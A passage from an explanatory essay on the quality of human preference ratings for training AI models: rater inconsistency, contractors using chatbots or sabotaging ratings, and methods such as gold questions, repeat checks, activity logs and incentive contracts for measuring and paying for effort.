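### Carelessness or a question with no settled answer?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against inattention as a simpler explanation for many of these results. They found that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks and rated unambiguous items consistently, and that it varied with the wording and type of content. Demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural traits explained little of it, so a company could not easily avoid the problem by screening raters.

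This is reasonable evidence against blaming a few lazy raters, but the same person can be careful with one item and careless with the next. Someone may read a reactor prompt closely and then drag the slider anywhere for "Hello". The researchers classified the "Hello" case as a non-attitude because a routine greeting gives people nothing to have an opinion about, but a bored rater could have produced the same three scores. Either way, the developer should drop the item, since more effort won't give anyone a considered view of "Hi there! How can I help you today?"

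Inconsistent people tend to give lower harm ratings, but this doesn't settle the matter either. Ghafouri and colleagues take it as a sign that inconsistency is more than random error, but guessing could also produce this pattern. Random answers on a scale from 0 to 100 average 50, so guessing will lower the mean if careful people's ratings average more than that. The more consistent group could also include people who give every prompt 100 without reading it, which would raise its average.

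Individual cases can be more informative. One rater gave scores of 47 and 1 to the same response, which merely repeated the question. A careful reader should notice that both times, so the scores suggest that the rater didn't read it properly on one occasion. But a thoughtful person could see the Kanye West answer as balanced one day and evasive the next. A developer can therefore compare a rater's repeated scores on clear items with the same rater's repeated scores on contested ones. If only the contested scores change, the question is probably unsettled.

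### Asking a chatbot

Some raters get a chatbot to do the work. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, for the news site 404 Media, that contractors working on OpenAI's models had been fired for this. He drew on internal documents and interviews with three contractors, who stayed anonymous because they were not allowed to talk to the press.

Two of the three said that people had been fired or taken off projects for using AI. One claimed that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught, but Cox gives no count. Another admitted to using AI and showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Two of the three worked for Mercor, a company that hires experts to train AI models. Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that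 it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. Although the ban is well documented, the claim that people often break it is based on the accounts of a few anonymous workers.

The documents also set rules for reviewers, the contractors who check other contractors' work. Reviewers must not use AI-detection tools, which the documents describe as unreliable. They must not use AI themselves, even to translate or to correct grammar with a tool such as Grammarly. If they suspect a contractor of using AI, they must not say why, because the contractor could then learn what to hide. Reviewers look for repetitive words, too many em dashes and very fast work, and are supposed to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue.

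Most of these clues require a piece of writing, so reviewers are more likely to catch AI use in the written parts of the job, such as explanations, than in the comparisons. When a rater pastes two responses into a chatbot and clicks on the one it recommends, the only evidence is the time taken, and the rater can easily wait a few minutes before clicking.

HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* ("Inbreeding" in artificial intelligence) relays similar stories that AI trainers told *New Scientist* under false names. "Alice" said that only the most careless people got caught, because anyone could tell a chatbot to avoid the usual signs of AI use. "Bob" used AI himself before his employer promoted him to catch others who did. The employer's software took screenshots at random moments, which showed ChatGPT open in people's other tabs. "Carol" first used a chatbot to avoid mistakes.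 She was terrified of losing her income, so she asked it to check her work against the guidelines. After that it became easier to put everything through one.

### How many crowd workers use AI?

Researchers have measured online workers' AI use mostly in surveys and writing tasks. In 2023 Veselovsky and colleagues hired 44 people and estimated that they had used AI for 33–46% of the work. Equity Mates' *The people paid to train AI are outsourcing their work to AI* is one of many popular accounts of that study.

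More recent figures vary widely between platforms. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, with about 50 Americans on each. Its checks flagged 8% of the Prolific participants and 83.7% of those on Mechanical Turk for using a language model, even though all of them had approval rates above 98%. The 8% is only four people, so the true rate on Prolific could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some of them were working together.

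Prolific's own research found little sign on most platforms of AI agents, programs that can complete a survey without a person. The study used participants with high approval ratings, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). The political scientist Sean Westwood, who declined to collaborate on the study, noted that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outside researchers test its detection tool. The finding also does not show how many human participants consult a chatbot.

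*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers instead of workers. Of 100 who had paid crowd workers to write free text, 44 said they had seen AI-generated responses. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, perhaps because they had run more studies or knew better what to look for. Most judged by signs in the writing, such as an AI-like style, but in nine cases workers had told them about using AI.

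None of these figures measures how often raters use chatbots for preference comparisons. Clicking on one of two answers is less work than writing a paragraph, so raters have less to gain from a chatbot, but they are also less likely to be caught using one.

A chatbot's choices may well be better than guesses, and on some factual questions better than a tired person's judgement. But answers from raters who consult the same chatbot will share its biases and agree with one another, which makes the work look reliable. The developer also pays for human feedback but gets AI feedback, and may later use it as a human check on other AI feedback.

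### Choosing the worse answer on purpose

Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies. This person described either paying no attention and choosing at random, or deliberately choosing the worst output to sabotage the training. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, which quotes more of the interview, the contractor doubted that this made much difference because hundreds of other people were also rating, but felt like someone "getting paid to make AI worse". This one anonymous account doesn't show how common sabotage is.

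The contractor's doubt is partly justified. A saboteur, who always reports the opposite of a careful judgement, cancels out one careful rater, so the two together contribute no more information than two raters who guess at random. A saboteur therefore does twice as much damage as a guesser, but the damage is still very small in a large pool of careful raters.

Other raters offer less protection against a saboteur if they work on different material. If only three people rate answers about a rare disease or in a less common language, a saboteur among them supplies a third of the ratings.

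While Ziegler and colleagues were training a model to continue stories cheerfully, a bug in their code flipped the sign of the reward, which reversed all the preferences. The researchers had told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else, however innocent the story's opening. Its output was still natural language. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

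## How can effort be measured without an answer key?

A company can't see how much thought a rater puts into a rating, but it can choose which comparisons the rater sees. In most checks on effort, the company slips in some comparisons for which it knows how a careful rater would respond.

### Gold questions

A gold question is a task with a known answer, mixed in with ordinary tasks. A few preference comparisons are clear enough to serve as gold questions. Almost everyone will agree that a refusal to help with cyberbullying is safer than a list of tips. Suppose careful raters get such questions right 98% of the time. A rater who guesses on half of them will get 74% right. By the approximation used earlier for expert audits, distinguishing these two raters with a 5% risk of error each way takes about 16 gold questions, compared with about 177 typical comparisons in an audit.

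*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives two criteria for choosing test questions. The answer should be certain, because if careful people would split evenly on a question, a "wrong" answer can't be used to judge effort. The question should also have the same format as the ordinary tasks and come from the same mix of material. Otherwise raters may recognise the test questions and be careful only on those. Raters could have done this in Ziegler and colleagues' study, where the model changed during training but the test questions stayed the same.

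Liu, Cai and colleagues use an existing reward model to find suitable questions in bulk. For each pair of responses, the model estimates the probability p̂ that people would prefer the first. They define certainty as 2|p̂ − ½|, which is 0 when p̂ is ½ and 1 when p̂ is 0 or 1. A pair with p̂ = 0.99 scores 0.98, and one with p̂ = 0.6 scores 0.2. The company takes the highest-scoring pairs from the batch it already planned to send out, so they look like the rest.

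The researchers tested this on six preference datasets. In most of them, the reward model's prediction matched the recorded choice for more than 90% of the pairs in the most certain tenth. Some of those pairs still have disputed answers, and the researchers suggest that experts check the shortlist.

The experts should also check the reason for the reward model's high confidence. If it was trained on the choices of hurried raters who favored long answers, it will pick the longer response in many of its most confident pairs, and a rater who always does the same will score well on the test. A company can prevent this by making the shorter response correct in half of the gold questions, just as it would put the correct response on the left in half of them.

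### Attention checks and the Prolific experiment

An attention check is easier to write, because its text includes the response the rater should click. Pei and Yue (2022) show the two standard kinds. An instructed-response item is an instruction to click on "Agree". In an instructional manipulation check, a longer passage contains a hidden instruction to ignore the question below about feelings and tick "none of the above".

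A rater who fails such a check has probably skipped part of the text. But a rater can pass by reading the instruction, without weighing the two answers. The instructions are also easy to spot, and a chatbot can follow them. If the check is a choice between two options, about half of the raters who click at random will pass.

Liu, Cai and colleagues compared attention checks with gold questions on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. They showed 90 raters nine pairs of responses to risky prompts and asked them to pick the safer response in each pair. Two of the pairs were tests. For 45 raters, these were gold questions that the researchers had selected by reward-model confidence. The other 45 saw the same two pairs as attention checks, with an instruction added to the prompt to select a particular response. The researchers promised everyone a bonus worth half the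 base pay for passing both tests, and measured accuracy on the other seven pairs.

| Type of test | Accuracy of raters who passed both tests | Accuracy of raters who failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Attention checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Both kinds of test separated better raters from worse ones. Gold questions appeared to do it better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Each group had 45 raters, and with only seven other pairs, the gaps of 11.1 and 7.0 points amount to about three-quarters of a question and half a question per rater.

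One of the attention checks was also a poor test of care. In the version printed in the paper, the added sentence told raters to select a response explaining how to hurt an ex-partner on social media, although their task was to choose the safer response. A rater who judged the content but missed the added sentence would fail. Any careful raters who failed this way would have raised the failing group's average accuracy and narrowed the gap.

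The experiment does not show that gold questions make people try harder. Careful or capable people would do better on both the gold questions and the other seven pairs even if the test affected no one. All 90 raters faced some kind of test and could earn the bonus, so there was no untested group for comparison. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest that gold questions influenced behaviour more strongly, but the gap could also be larger because gold questions measured the relevant skill better, since they asked for the same kind of judgement as the other seven pairs.

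Object detection, where workers mark the objects in a picture, provides better evidence about effort. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* examines "visible" gold questions, which give workers feedback on their answers. Testing workers both at the start and regularly during the job sustained quality significantly better than doing only one. Adding warnings and bonuses improved it further. Gold questions can therefore help sustain effort when workers know about them and the results have consequences. In preference work, a company can give such definite feedback only on the clearest comparisons.

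### How raters can find the gold questions

Raters can also work together to identify gold questions. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018), in *All That Glitters is Gold*, designed a browser plug-in to show how easy this would be. It turns each task a worker sees into a short digital fingerprint and sends that to a shared server. An ordinary task goes to only a few workers, but gold questions come from a small stock, so each goes to many. Over time, the server can pick out the tasks that keep recurring, and the plug-in marks them as likely gold. Similar tasks have similar fingerprints, so the company can't hide a gold question by changing a few words.

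Checco and colleagues simulated the scheme with the records of two real jobs, in which people had classified sentences by political topic. They assumed that every worker used the plug-in. Once the plug-in had enough data, the simulated workers spent time only on the marked questions and clicked at random on the others.

In the first job, which had 336 workers, they could finish in as little as a fifth of the original time. This worked best when gold questions were scarce or when few people saw each ordinary question. In the second job, which had 230 workers, they needed about half the original time. Average accuracy on the gold questions stayed above 70% in both jobs, which was high enough to avoid rejection.

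For two-way comparisons, a pass mark of 70% would be too low even without a plug-in. A rater who guesses on half the questions, and so gets 74% right on average, would pass a ten-question test about three times in four. Someone who flipped a coin for every question would pass about one time in six.

Real workers may be less cynical than the simulated ones. In the follow-up paper *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini report that workers who used the system spent more time on the marked questions but did not neglect the others, so the overall quality of their work went up.

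Preference data can be especially easy to search in this way. If most pairs get only one vote, two raters who compare notes will know that any pair they have both seen is special. One defence is to send many ordinary pairs to several raters, as Stiennon and colleagues did with 10–20% of theirs. Another is to use more gold questions, but Checco and colleagues estimated that raising the share of these questions from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to the cost of their first job, because experts have to supply the answers. Selecting questions with a reward model should be cheaper, and might give a company enough to replace its gold questions often.

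### Why easy questions say little about hard ones

A rater can do well on clear-cut gold questions and still be careless with everything else. It takes a few seconds to see that one response helps a bully and the other doesn't. The same rater may guess whenever both responses look reasonable, and will still get 98% of the gold questions right. The formulas for effort assume that a rater takes the same care with every comparison, but gold questions usually need the least care. The Prolific experiment can't show whether passing raters also take care with close comparisons, because the other seven pairs had fairly clear answers too.

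Guessing does little harm when two answers are close in quality, but it does more harm when they only look close. In the landlord example, the long, warm answer seems at least as good as the short one until the rater looks up the 30-day deadline.

Companies could write gold questions in which a confident answer contains one false but checkable claim and the instructions make that error decisive. Experts would have to write these questions. A reward model that can't detect the false claim might be unsure which response is better, or might confidently choose the wrong one.

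### Asking the same question twice

A self-consistency check does not require a right answer. Liu and colleagues propose that the company show a rater some comparisons twice, some time apart, and count how often the two choices match.

Even careful people sometimes change their minds. Liu and colleagues describe this instability with a number δ (the Greek letter delta), which is the share of comparisons on which a careful rater's second answer is no better than a coin flip relative to the first. Half of those coin flips match by luck, so a careful rater repeats the same choice with probability 1 − δ/2. A rater who guesses repeats it with probability ½. For a rater who takes care on a share η of comparisons, the chance of a match is therefore

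P(same choice) = η(1 − δ/2) + (1 − η)/2 = ½ + η(1 − δ)/2

Suppose δ is 0.2. A rater who always takes care (η = 1) will then match 90% of the time, and one who guesses half the time (η = 0.5) will match 70% of the time. To tell them apart with a 5% risk of error each way, the company needs about

n = [1.645 × (√(0.9 × 0.1) + √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.9 − 0.7)]² ≈ 39

repeated pairs. For a rater who does 1,000 comparisons a week, that is about 4% more work. Smaller lapses are still hard to catch. Distinguishing 95% care from 80% would take about 380 repeats.

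The formula is the same as the one for an expert audit, except that 1 − δ replaces c. Repeats are therefore more informative per item whenever careful raters agree with their own earlier choices more often than with the expert (1 − δ > c). If they match the expert 73% of the time, for example, they need to match themselves more than 73% of the time for repeats to do better.

This is likely when people have different but stable tastes. A rater who always prefers warm answers will often disagree with an expert who likes dry ones, but will keep making the same choices. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a different task, where people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a substantial delay, with the order reversed, every new rating was within one point of the old one. Yet different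 people agreed only modestly about overall similarity, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.373, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The one-point margin is generous, however, because two random clicks on a five-point scale would fall within it 52% of the time.

Asking a rater the same question twice loses its advantage over an expert audit if people's tastes are unstable. Suppose a 70–30 split arises because each person chooses A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, rather than because people fall into two camps with fixed preferences. A careful rater will then give the same answer twice with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, which is also the probability of agreeing with an expert who has the same leanings.

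### How stable are careful raters?

A value of 0.2 for δ may be too optimistic. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people preferred the same response again after three days in 68.0% of cases, and in only 73.9% of cases where they had first called one response "much better". If the 68.0% came from careful people making two-way choices, δ would be 0.64, and the company would need about 307 repeats instead of 39. For two-way choices, δ is probably lower than 0.64, because the study also allowed ties.

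The company needs a good estimate of δ to interpret a rater's score. A match rate of 70% could come from a rater who guesses half the time if δ is 0.2, or from one who is always careful if δ is 0.6. The best comparison is with trusted raters who see the same pairs twice, with the same delay in between.

The formula also assumes that a rater is careful on both viewings of a pair or on neither. A rater who decides each time whether to bother will be careful on both viewings less often. If effort is 0.5 on each viewing, the match rate falls to 60%, and about 19 repeats are enough. A 70% match rate would then mean that the rater takes care about 71% of the time, not 50%.

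Memory, by contrast, can make careless raters look consistent. If a pair comes back after ten minutes, a rater may recognise it and repeat their first choice without judging the pair again, even if that choice was a guess. A longer delay reduces this problem but gives people more time to change their minds for good reasons. Raters who want to cheat could also keep a record of their choices without anyone else's help, whereas they would need help to find gold questions.

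### Consistent but careless

The biggest weakness of repeats is that many shortcuts are perfectly consistent. A rater who always picks the longer response will match every time, while a careful rater has only about a 1.6% chance of matching on all 39 pairs when δ is 0.2. A company should therefore be suspicious of a perfect score, although a rater with a good memory could also get one.

When raters see the same pair of responses twice, swapping the sides the second time exposes those who always click left, because they will choose a different response. It won't expose those who always pick the longer response, because their choice will stay the same.

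Gold questions and repeats detect different habits, as the calculations below show. The calculations assume that careful raters get 98% of gold questions right, that the correct response is equally likely to be on the left or the right and equally likely to be the longer or the shorter one, that repeats swap the sides, and that δ is 0.2.

| What the rater does | Gold questions right | Repeats that match |
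|---|---|---|
| Takes care on every comparison | 98% | 90% |
| Guesses on half of all comparisons | 74% | 70% |
| Always picks the response on the left | 50% | 0% |
| Always picks the longer response | 50% | 100% |
| Takes care on obvious pairs and guesses on the rest | 98% | 70%, if half the repeated pairs are obvious |
| Judges with care and reports the opposite | 2% | 90% |

The rater who takes care only on obvious pairs is the hardest of these to identify, because a careful rater might also answer difficult pairs inconsistently. The company would have to compare that rater with others on the same repeated pairs. A rater who pastes every comparison into a good chatbot would probably pass both checks.

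Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating items in a later session to detect missing opinions, rewording them to detect opinions that depend on phrasing, and shuffling their order to detect satisficing. A company could also test whether raters just pick the longer response by padding the shorter one with harmless filler until it is the longer of the two. A rater who then switches to it was probably choosing by length.

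Such checks won't find a careful rater who always misunderstands the question in the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking raters how they interpret the criteria, or looking for items that different groups of raters answer in systematically different ways.

### When the raters are ordinary users

Chatbot companies also collect comparisons from their users. ChatGPT, for example, occasionally shows users two responses and asks which is better. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) points out that companies can't easily test users with gold questions or repeats, because users choose their own prompts and have no duty to answer anything twice.

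Cai and Li propose taking the two responses from different models, one stronger than the other. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's response more often, while careless users will pick each model about half the time. If μ is the share of comparisons in which careful users prefer the stronger model, a user with effort level η chooses it with probability

½ + η(μ − ½)

Each comparison works like a gold question whose answer is right only on average, so the company needs many of them. If μ is 0.7, the company needs about 240 comparisons to tell a user who always takes care from one who guesses half the time.

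The company also has to estimate μ separately. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive, if μ is 0.6, or attentive only a fifth of the time, if μ is 1. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts estimate μ from a few tens of examples. Even then, a user who always picks the longer answer will look attentive if the stronger model writes longer answers.

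### What time and activity logs can show

A time log can show that a rater chose too quickly to have read the text. At 250 words a minute, the 800 words in the landlord example take more than three minutes to read, so a rater who chooses after five seconds can't have read them all. A choice after one minute is harder to interpret, because the rater may have found a serious error in one response and had no reason to finish reading it.

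Quick answers can even be a sign of a strong opinion. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) note that people often decide faster when they strongly prefer one option, but that times also depend on the person and the difficulty of the task. Their method for training reward models therefore treats a quick choice as a stronger preference than a slow one by the same rater. In simulations designed so that time depended on strength of preference, the method needed 61–83% as many comparisons as standard training to reach the same performance.

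Kaufmann and colleagues used real response times as a sign of how strong a preference was in MultiPref, a dataset with ratings by 227 crowd workers, four for each comparison. The resulting reward model performed poorly, even though they compared times only within each worker's answers and adjusted for text length. When they used agreement among the four workers instead, accuracy on a separate benchmark rose by 3.0 percentage points over standard training. The times may have been uninformative because workers also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices. The study did not test whether time could measure effort, but the same extra tasks would make it hard to tell how long someone had spent reading.

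A strict minimum time can also penalise workers who are simply quick and good at the job, as Checco and colleagues warn. Raters who know about the minimum can wait before clicking. It is safer to compare each rater's time on a task with their own times on other tasks. If someone takes as long over 100 words as over 800, the company has a reason to look more closely, though not proof of carelessness.

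Activity logs can also show whether the rater scrolled to the end or opened a source to check a claim. But they too are easy to fake, and they don't record what the rater was thinking. A rater can get around random screenshots, like those "Bob" described, by using a chatbot on a phone.

### A second layer of reviewers

Human reviewers can notice problems that don't show up in a score, such as a rater who has misunderstood an instruction. This is easier when raters explain their choices in writing. But reviewing a comparison properly takes about as long as rating it, and somebody has to check the reviewers too.

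Reviewers have the same reasons to save effort as raters. If they can see the rater's choice, approving it is easiest. Suppose a reviewer who judged every comparison would agree with 73% of a careful rater's choices and 61.5% of the choices of a rater who guesses half the time. If the reviewer judges only a fifth of the comparisons and approves the rest unread, the approval rates become 94.6% and 92.3%. Both raters now look excellent, and the gap between them has shrunk from 11.5 percentage points to 2.3.

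Hiding the first choice until the reviewer has made their own would prevent this kind of automatic approval. The company can also plant wrong choices in the reviewer's queue and count how many the reviewer corrects. These planted choices are gold questions for reviewers and have the same limitation. A reviewer who reliably corrects a vote for the cyberbullying tips may still approve the landlord answer without looking up the deadline.

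## How should raters be paid?

A careful rater needs about six minutes for the landlord comparison, including time to look up the 30-day deadline. At $2 per comparison, that rater earns $20 an hour. Someone who glances at the layout and clicks after one minute earns $120 an hour. Paying per completed task (a piece rate) therefore makes carelessness profitable unless the company can detect it.

An hourly wage of $20 removes the reward for hurrying, but raters may instead take longer than they need. The company pays $2 for a careful judgement that takes six minutes and $4 if the rater takes twelve, whether the extra time went on a closer reading or on a phone call. A rater can also click after one minute and do something else for the next five. Economists call such problems moral hazard. A worker has a reason to put in less effort when the employer can't see it.

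### Why pay for volume can lower quality

Piece rates can work very well when bad work is easy to notice. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) cites the economist Edward Lazear's study of a car-glass company, where workers' performance improved significantly after the company switched from hourly wages to pay per unit installed. In that job, a customer soon notices a leaking windscreen. Piece rates are riskier for raters because nobody may ever notice that a rater didn't read a comparison.

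Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs in which the employer can measure some parts of the work better than others. Suppose a rater divides effort between getting through comparisons (t₁) and judging them well (t₂), and the company pays a₁ and a₂ per unit for whatever it can measure of each. In a simple version of their model, the rater chooses t₁ and t₂ to maximise

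a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂)

where C is the personal cost of effort and depends only on the total. An extra unit of effort is equally tiring wherever it goes, so the rater puts it where it earns more. If the company can't measure judgement, a₂ is 0, and any piece rate draws all the effort into volume. Real raters may also take some pride in their work, so the shift is usually less complete.

Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the volume of work is easy to measure and workers respond strongly to incentives. The harder it is to measure one part of a job, the weaker the incentives should be for the parts that compete with it for workers' effort. The result depends on people being willing to put in a reasonable amount of effort without extra reward, because otherwise a fixed wage won't get them to work either quickly or carefully.

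Quality bonuses can have the same fault as piece rates. If a bonus depends only on gold questions, raters take less care with any question that doesn't look like one.

Besides changing the pay, an employer can restrict what people do during working hours, as companies do when they install screenshot software on hourly raters' computers. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving easily measured tasks to one worker, with stronger incentives, and the rest to another. For example, a company could pay some raters a bonus for clear-cut safety comparisons and others an hourly wage for long technical ones.

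Many companies combine hourly pay with a time limit, which partly turns it back into a piece rate. If the limit for the landlord comparison is four minutes and the company doesn't pay for overruns, the careful rater gets $1.33 for six minutes' work, or about $13 an hour, and so loses money by looking up the deadline.

### What happened when researchers changed the pay

In 2009 Winter Mason and Duncan Watts of Yahoo Research tested whether higher pay improved people's work on Mechanical Turk. In one task, described in the Pennsylvania Gazette, people sorted traffic images at three rates of pay and several levels of difficulty. Better-paid workers completed more tasks but did not do them any better. They also thought their work was worth more, so they may have felt no better rewarded than the others. The form of payment made more difference. A quota, which pays only for a completed set of work,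 produced better results for less money than an equivalent piece rate.

Ho and colleagues found that pay could improve quality on the same platform. They gave 1,000 workers an article of 500 to 700 words with 20 planted spelling mistakes. Base pay was $0.50. Some got nothing more, some got an extra $1 unconditionally, and others could earn the $1 by finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found.

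Workers who had to earn the $1 bonus and workers who got it unconditionally both found 1.3 more typos on average than those on base pay alone. The conditional bonus was cheaper because fewer than half the workers offered it earned it, so average pay in that group was $0.97 instead of $1.50.

The improvement under unconditional pay seems to contradict Mason and Watts. Ho and colleagues point out that on Mechanical Turk a customer can reject the work, in which case the worker gets nothing and their approval rating falls. Workers may therefore treat even flat pay as depending on quality. The researchers write a worker's expected gain from work of quality q as

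base pay × P(accepted | q) + bonus × P(bonus | q) − cost of producing q

where both probabilities are the worker's own guesses. Higher base pay gives a worker more to lose from a rejection. To test this idea, the researchers told some workers that finding a single typo would guarantee their base pay, and put one in the first two lines. When there was no bonus, these workers found 1.5 fewer typos than workers without the guarantee.

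In follow-up experiments, a bonus of only five cents made little difference. Workers found an average of 1.4 more typos for each extra dollar of bonus, although the benefit shrank at higher amounts. Pass marks of 25% and 75% raised the count by 1.1 and 1.2 typos respectively, though the statistical evidence was weaker for the 25% mark. A pass mark of 100% had no clear effect, perhaps because some workers gave up.

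The researchers told another group they needed to find five typos. Each article contained 20, so this was practically the same as the 25% mark, but workers given the number found 1.9 fewer typos than those given the percentage. Workers given the percentage may have aimed higher because they didn't know how many typos there were.

A bonus helped in only two of the four kinds of task that Ho and colleagues tried:

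| Task | Workers | Condition for a $1 bonus | Effect of the bonus | Did people who took longer do better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | 1,000 | 75% of the typos others found | 1.3 more typos found | Yes, by 0.42 typos per minute |
| Deciding whether two images were identical, 20 pairs | 800 invited | 80% correct | Better than flat pay of $0.50 or $1.50 | Yes, by 0.17 pairs per minute |
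| Copying out handwriting | 220 | 90% of words correct | No significant effect | No |
| Transcribing heavily accented speech | 400 | 80%, 85% or 90% of words correct | No significant effect | No |

Ho and colleagues conclude that bonuses work only on "effort-responsive" tasks, where people can do better by trying harder. Workers without a bonus already got 95.2% of the handwritten words right, so they had little room to improve. In the speech task they got only 75.4% right, but they seemed limited by how well they could understand the accents. This explanation rests on a pattern across four tasks, and the link between time spent and performance is only a correlation, since conscientious people may take longer and also do better for other reasons.

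### Do the results carry over to preference comparisons?

Comparisons can resemble any of these tasks. The landlord question is like proofreading, because a rater who spends longer on it is more likely to find the flaw. Choosing between a refusal and a list of cyberbullying tips is more like the handwriting task, since almost everyone who reads both will choose correctly. If two answers differ in a subtle point of cardiology, most raters will be like the workers who couldn't understand the accents. When two good answers are close, there may be no better one to find, however hard the rater tries.

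Ho and colleagues recommend a small pilot at fixed pay, in which the company plots the time people take against the quality of their work. For comparison tasks, the company would first need experts to decide the correct answers for a set of pairs, including difficult ones. If the pilot used only obvious pairs, it could look as though effort hardly matters in the whole job.

*Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared social, financial and mixed incentives on a task closer to RLHF. The two most successful schemes added almost half a correct answer to the control group's average of 2.08, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011). Both schemes tied a worker's pay to other workers' answers. The performance bonuses were only $0.03 on base pay of $0.30, so the experiment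 does not show what larger bonuses could have done.

The 2025 Prolific experiment by Liu, Cai and colleagues used preference data but offered every rater the same bonus, so it can't show whether the bonus improved ratings. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign raters to different kinds of pay and score them on both easy and hard pairs.

Even an effective bonus may be poor value. In the proofreading experiment, the conditional bonus nearly doubled the cost per worker, and a company could spend the same money on a second vote for each comparison. If careless raters guess at random and careful people are fairly evenly divided, the information in a vote is roughly proportional to η², the square of the effort level. Doubling the pay for each vote would be worthwhile only if it raised effort by at least about 41%, say from 0.6 to 0.85. However, extra votes help much less than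 extra care if raters all use the same shortcut.

### A contract for hidden effort

Liu and colleagues model what a company can achieve by linking pay to its checks. The company announces how it will pay, and the rater then chooses an effort level η. The rater gains from the money but bears the burden of effort, E(η), which rises faster as η approaches 1. The company gains from better data but has to pay for it.

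The contract has to satisfy two conditions. Under the participation constraint, the rater must expect to be at least as well off taking the job as turning it down. Under the incentive constraint, the pay must make the level of effort the company wants the best choice for the rater. If the company could see effort directly, it could agree on a wage for 90% care, and only the first condition would matter. Liu and colleagues use this case as a benchmark and ask how much worse the company does when it sees only the results of n checks, such as matches with an expert or repeated choices.

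The analysis covers two simple contracts. A pass-or-fail contract pays a base amount, plus a fixed bonus if enough of the checks succeed. A linear contract pays in proportion to the share of checks that succeed.

In the model, raters dislike risk. For example, they would rather have a certain $900 than an even chance of $600 or $1,200. Checks involve luck, so pay based on them is uncertain. The company has to pay raters more on average to make up for this, which causes most of its shortfall.

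### Why raters ease off towards a pass mark

Suppose a company shows a rater the same 40 comparisons twice and pays a bonus if the rater makes the same choice both times on at least 32 of them. Assume, as in the earlier example, that careful raters repeat their choice 90% of the time. If a rater's effort level drops from 0.9 to 0.85, their chance of earning the bonus falls from about 90% to about 82%.

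Now suppose the company uses 400 repeats and a pass mark of 320. The rater at 0.9 passes more than 99.9% of the time, and the one at 0.85 passes nearly 99% of the time. Slipping to 0.85 now lowers a rater's chance of the bonus by only about one percentage point, so better measurement has made it safer to ease off. The company can raise the pass mark until 0.9 is only just enough, but then some raters who keep to 0.9 will miss the bonus by chance.

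The same reasoning gives the rate at which the shortfall shrinks. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which a rater's expected score exceeds the pass mark. A little more effort raises the chance of passing by an amount roughly proportional to √n × exp(−z²/2). The rater eases off until this gain is worth no more than the effort it takes. The cost of effort doesn't depend on n, so exp(−z²/2) must shrink like 1/√n, which makes z approximately √(log n). At that distance, the chance of failing is roughly proportional to exp(−z²/2)/z, or

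1/√(n log n)

The company's shortfall shrinks at this rate too, because it has to compensate the rater for the risk of failing.

A linear contract has no pass mark, so raters can't ease off towards one without losing pay. An extra match earns them the same amount at 70% as at 90%. Luck still affects pay, but the variance of an average of n checks falls in proportion to 1/n, and so does the shortfall. Going from 40 checks to 400 divides the shortfall by 10 under a linear contract, but only by about 4 under a pass-or-fail one. Liu and colleagues prove that no contract can improve on the 1/n rate in their model.

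In an earlier analysis, Frick and colleagues favoured pass-or-fail contracts, under which the shortfall shrinks exponentially as checks increase. But they assumed the worker could choose only from a fixed list of effort levels, such as 80% or 90% care, and so couldn't ease off to 84%.

These results apply to large numbers of checks, so they don't show which contract is better with only 40. In Liu and colleagues' numerical examples, the linear contract's shortfall did shrink faster as the number of checks grew. But those examples assumed that careful raters contradict themselves on only 1% of repeated pairs, and people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were far less consistent than that.

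### How large would the reward have to be?

For raters who care only about their average pay and don't mind risk, Liu and colleagues derive a simple formula. As before, the chance that a checked item agrees with the standard is (1 + cη)/2, where c describes how informative the check is. If an agreeing item earns β dollars more than a disagreeing one, raising effort by a small amount increases expected pay by βc/2 times that amount. The rater stops trying harder when this no longer covers the extra cost of effort, E′(η). To get an effort level of η, the company therefore needs

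β = 2E′(η)/c

For example, suppose effort η costs the rater η²/2 dollars per item, so that E′(η) = η, and the target effort is 0.9. The reward β must then be 1.8/c dollars. If the rater could earn $2 elsewhere in the six minutes an item takes, average pay must be about $2.41 per item to cover both those lost earnings and the $0.405 cost of effort. A rater who does 400 items a week will then average $962.

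If the company checks 40 of the 400 items and applies the result to all of them, the contract looks like this:

| What the rater judges | c | Extra pay when an item agrees | Pay when an item disagrees | Typical swing in weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
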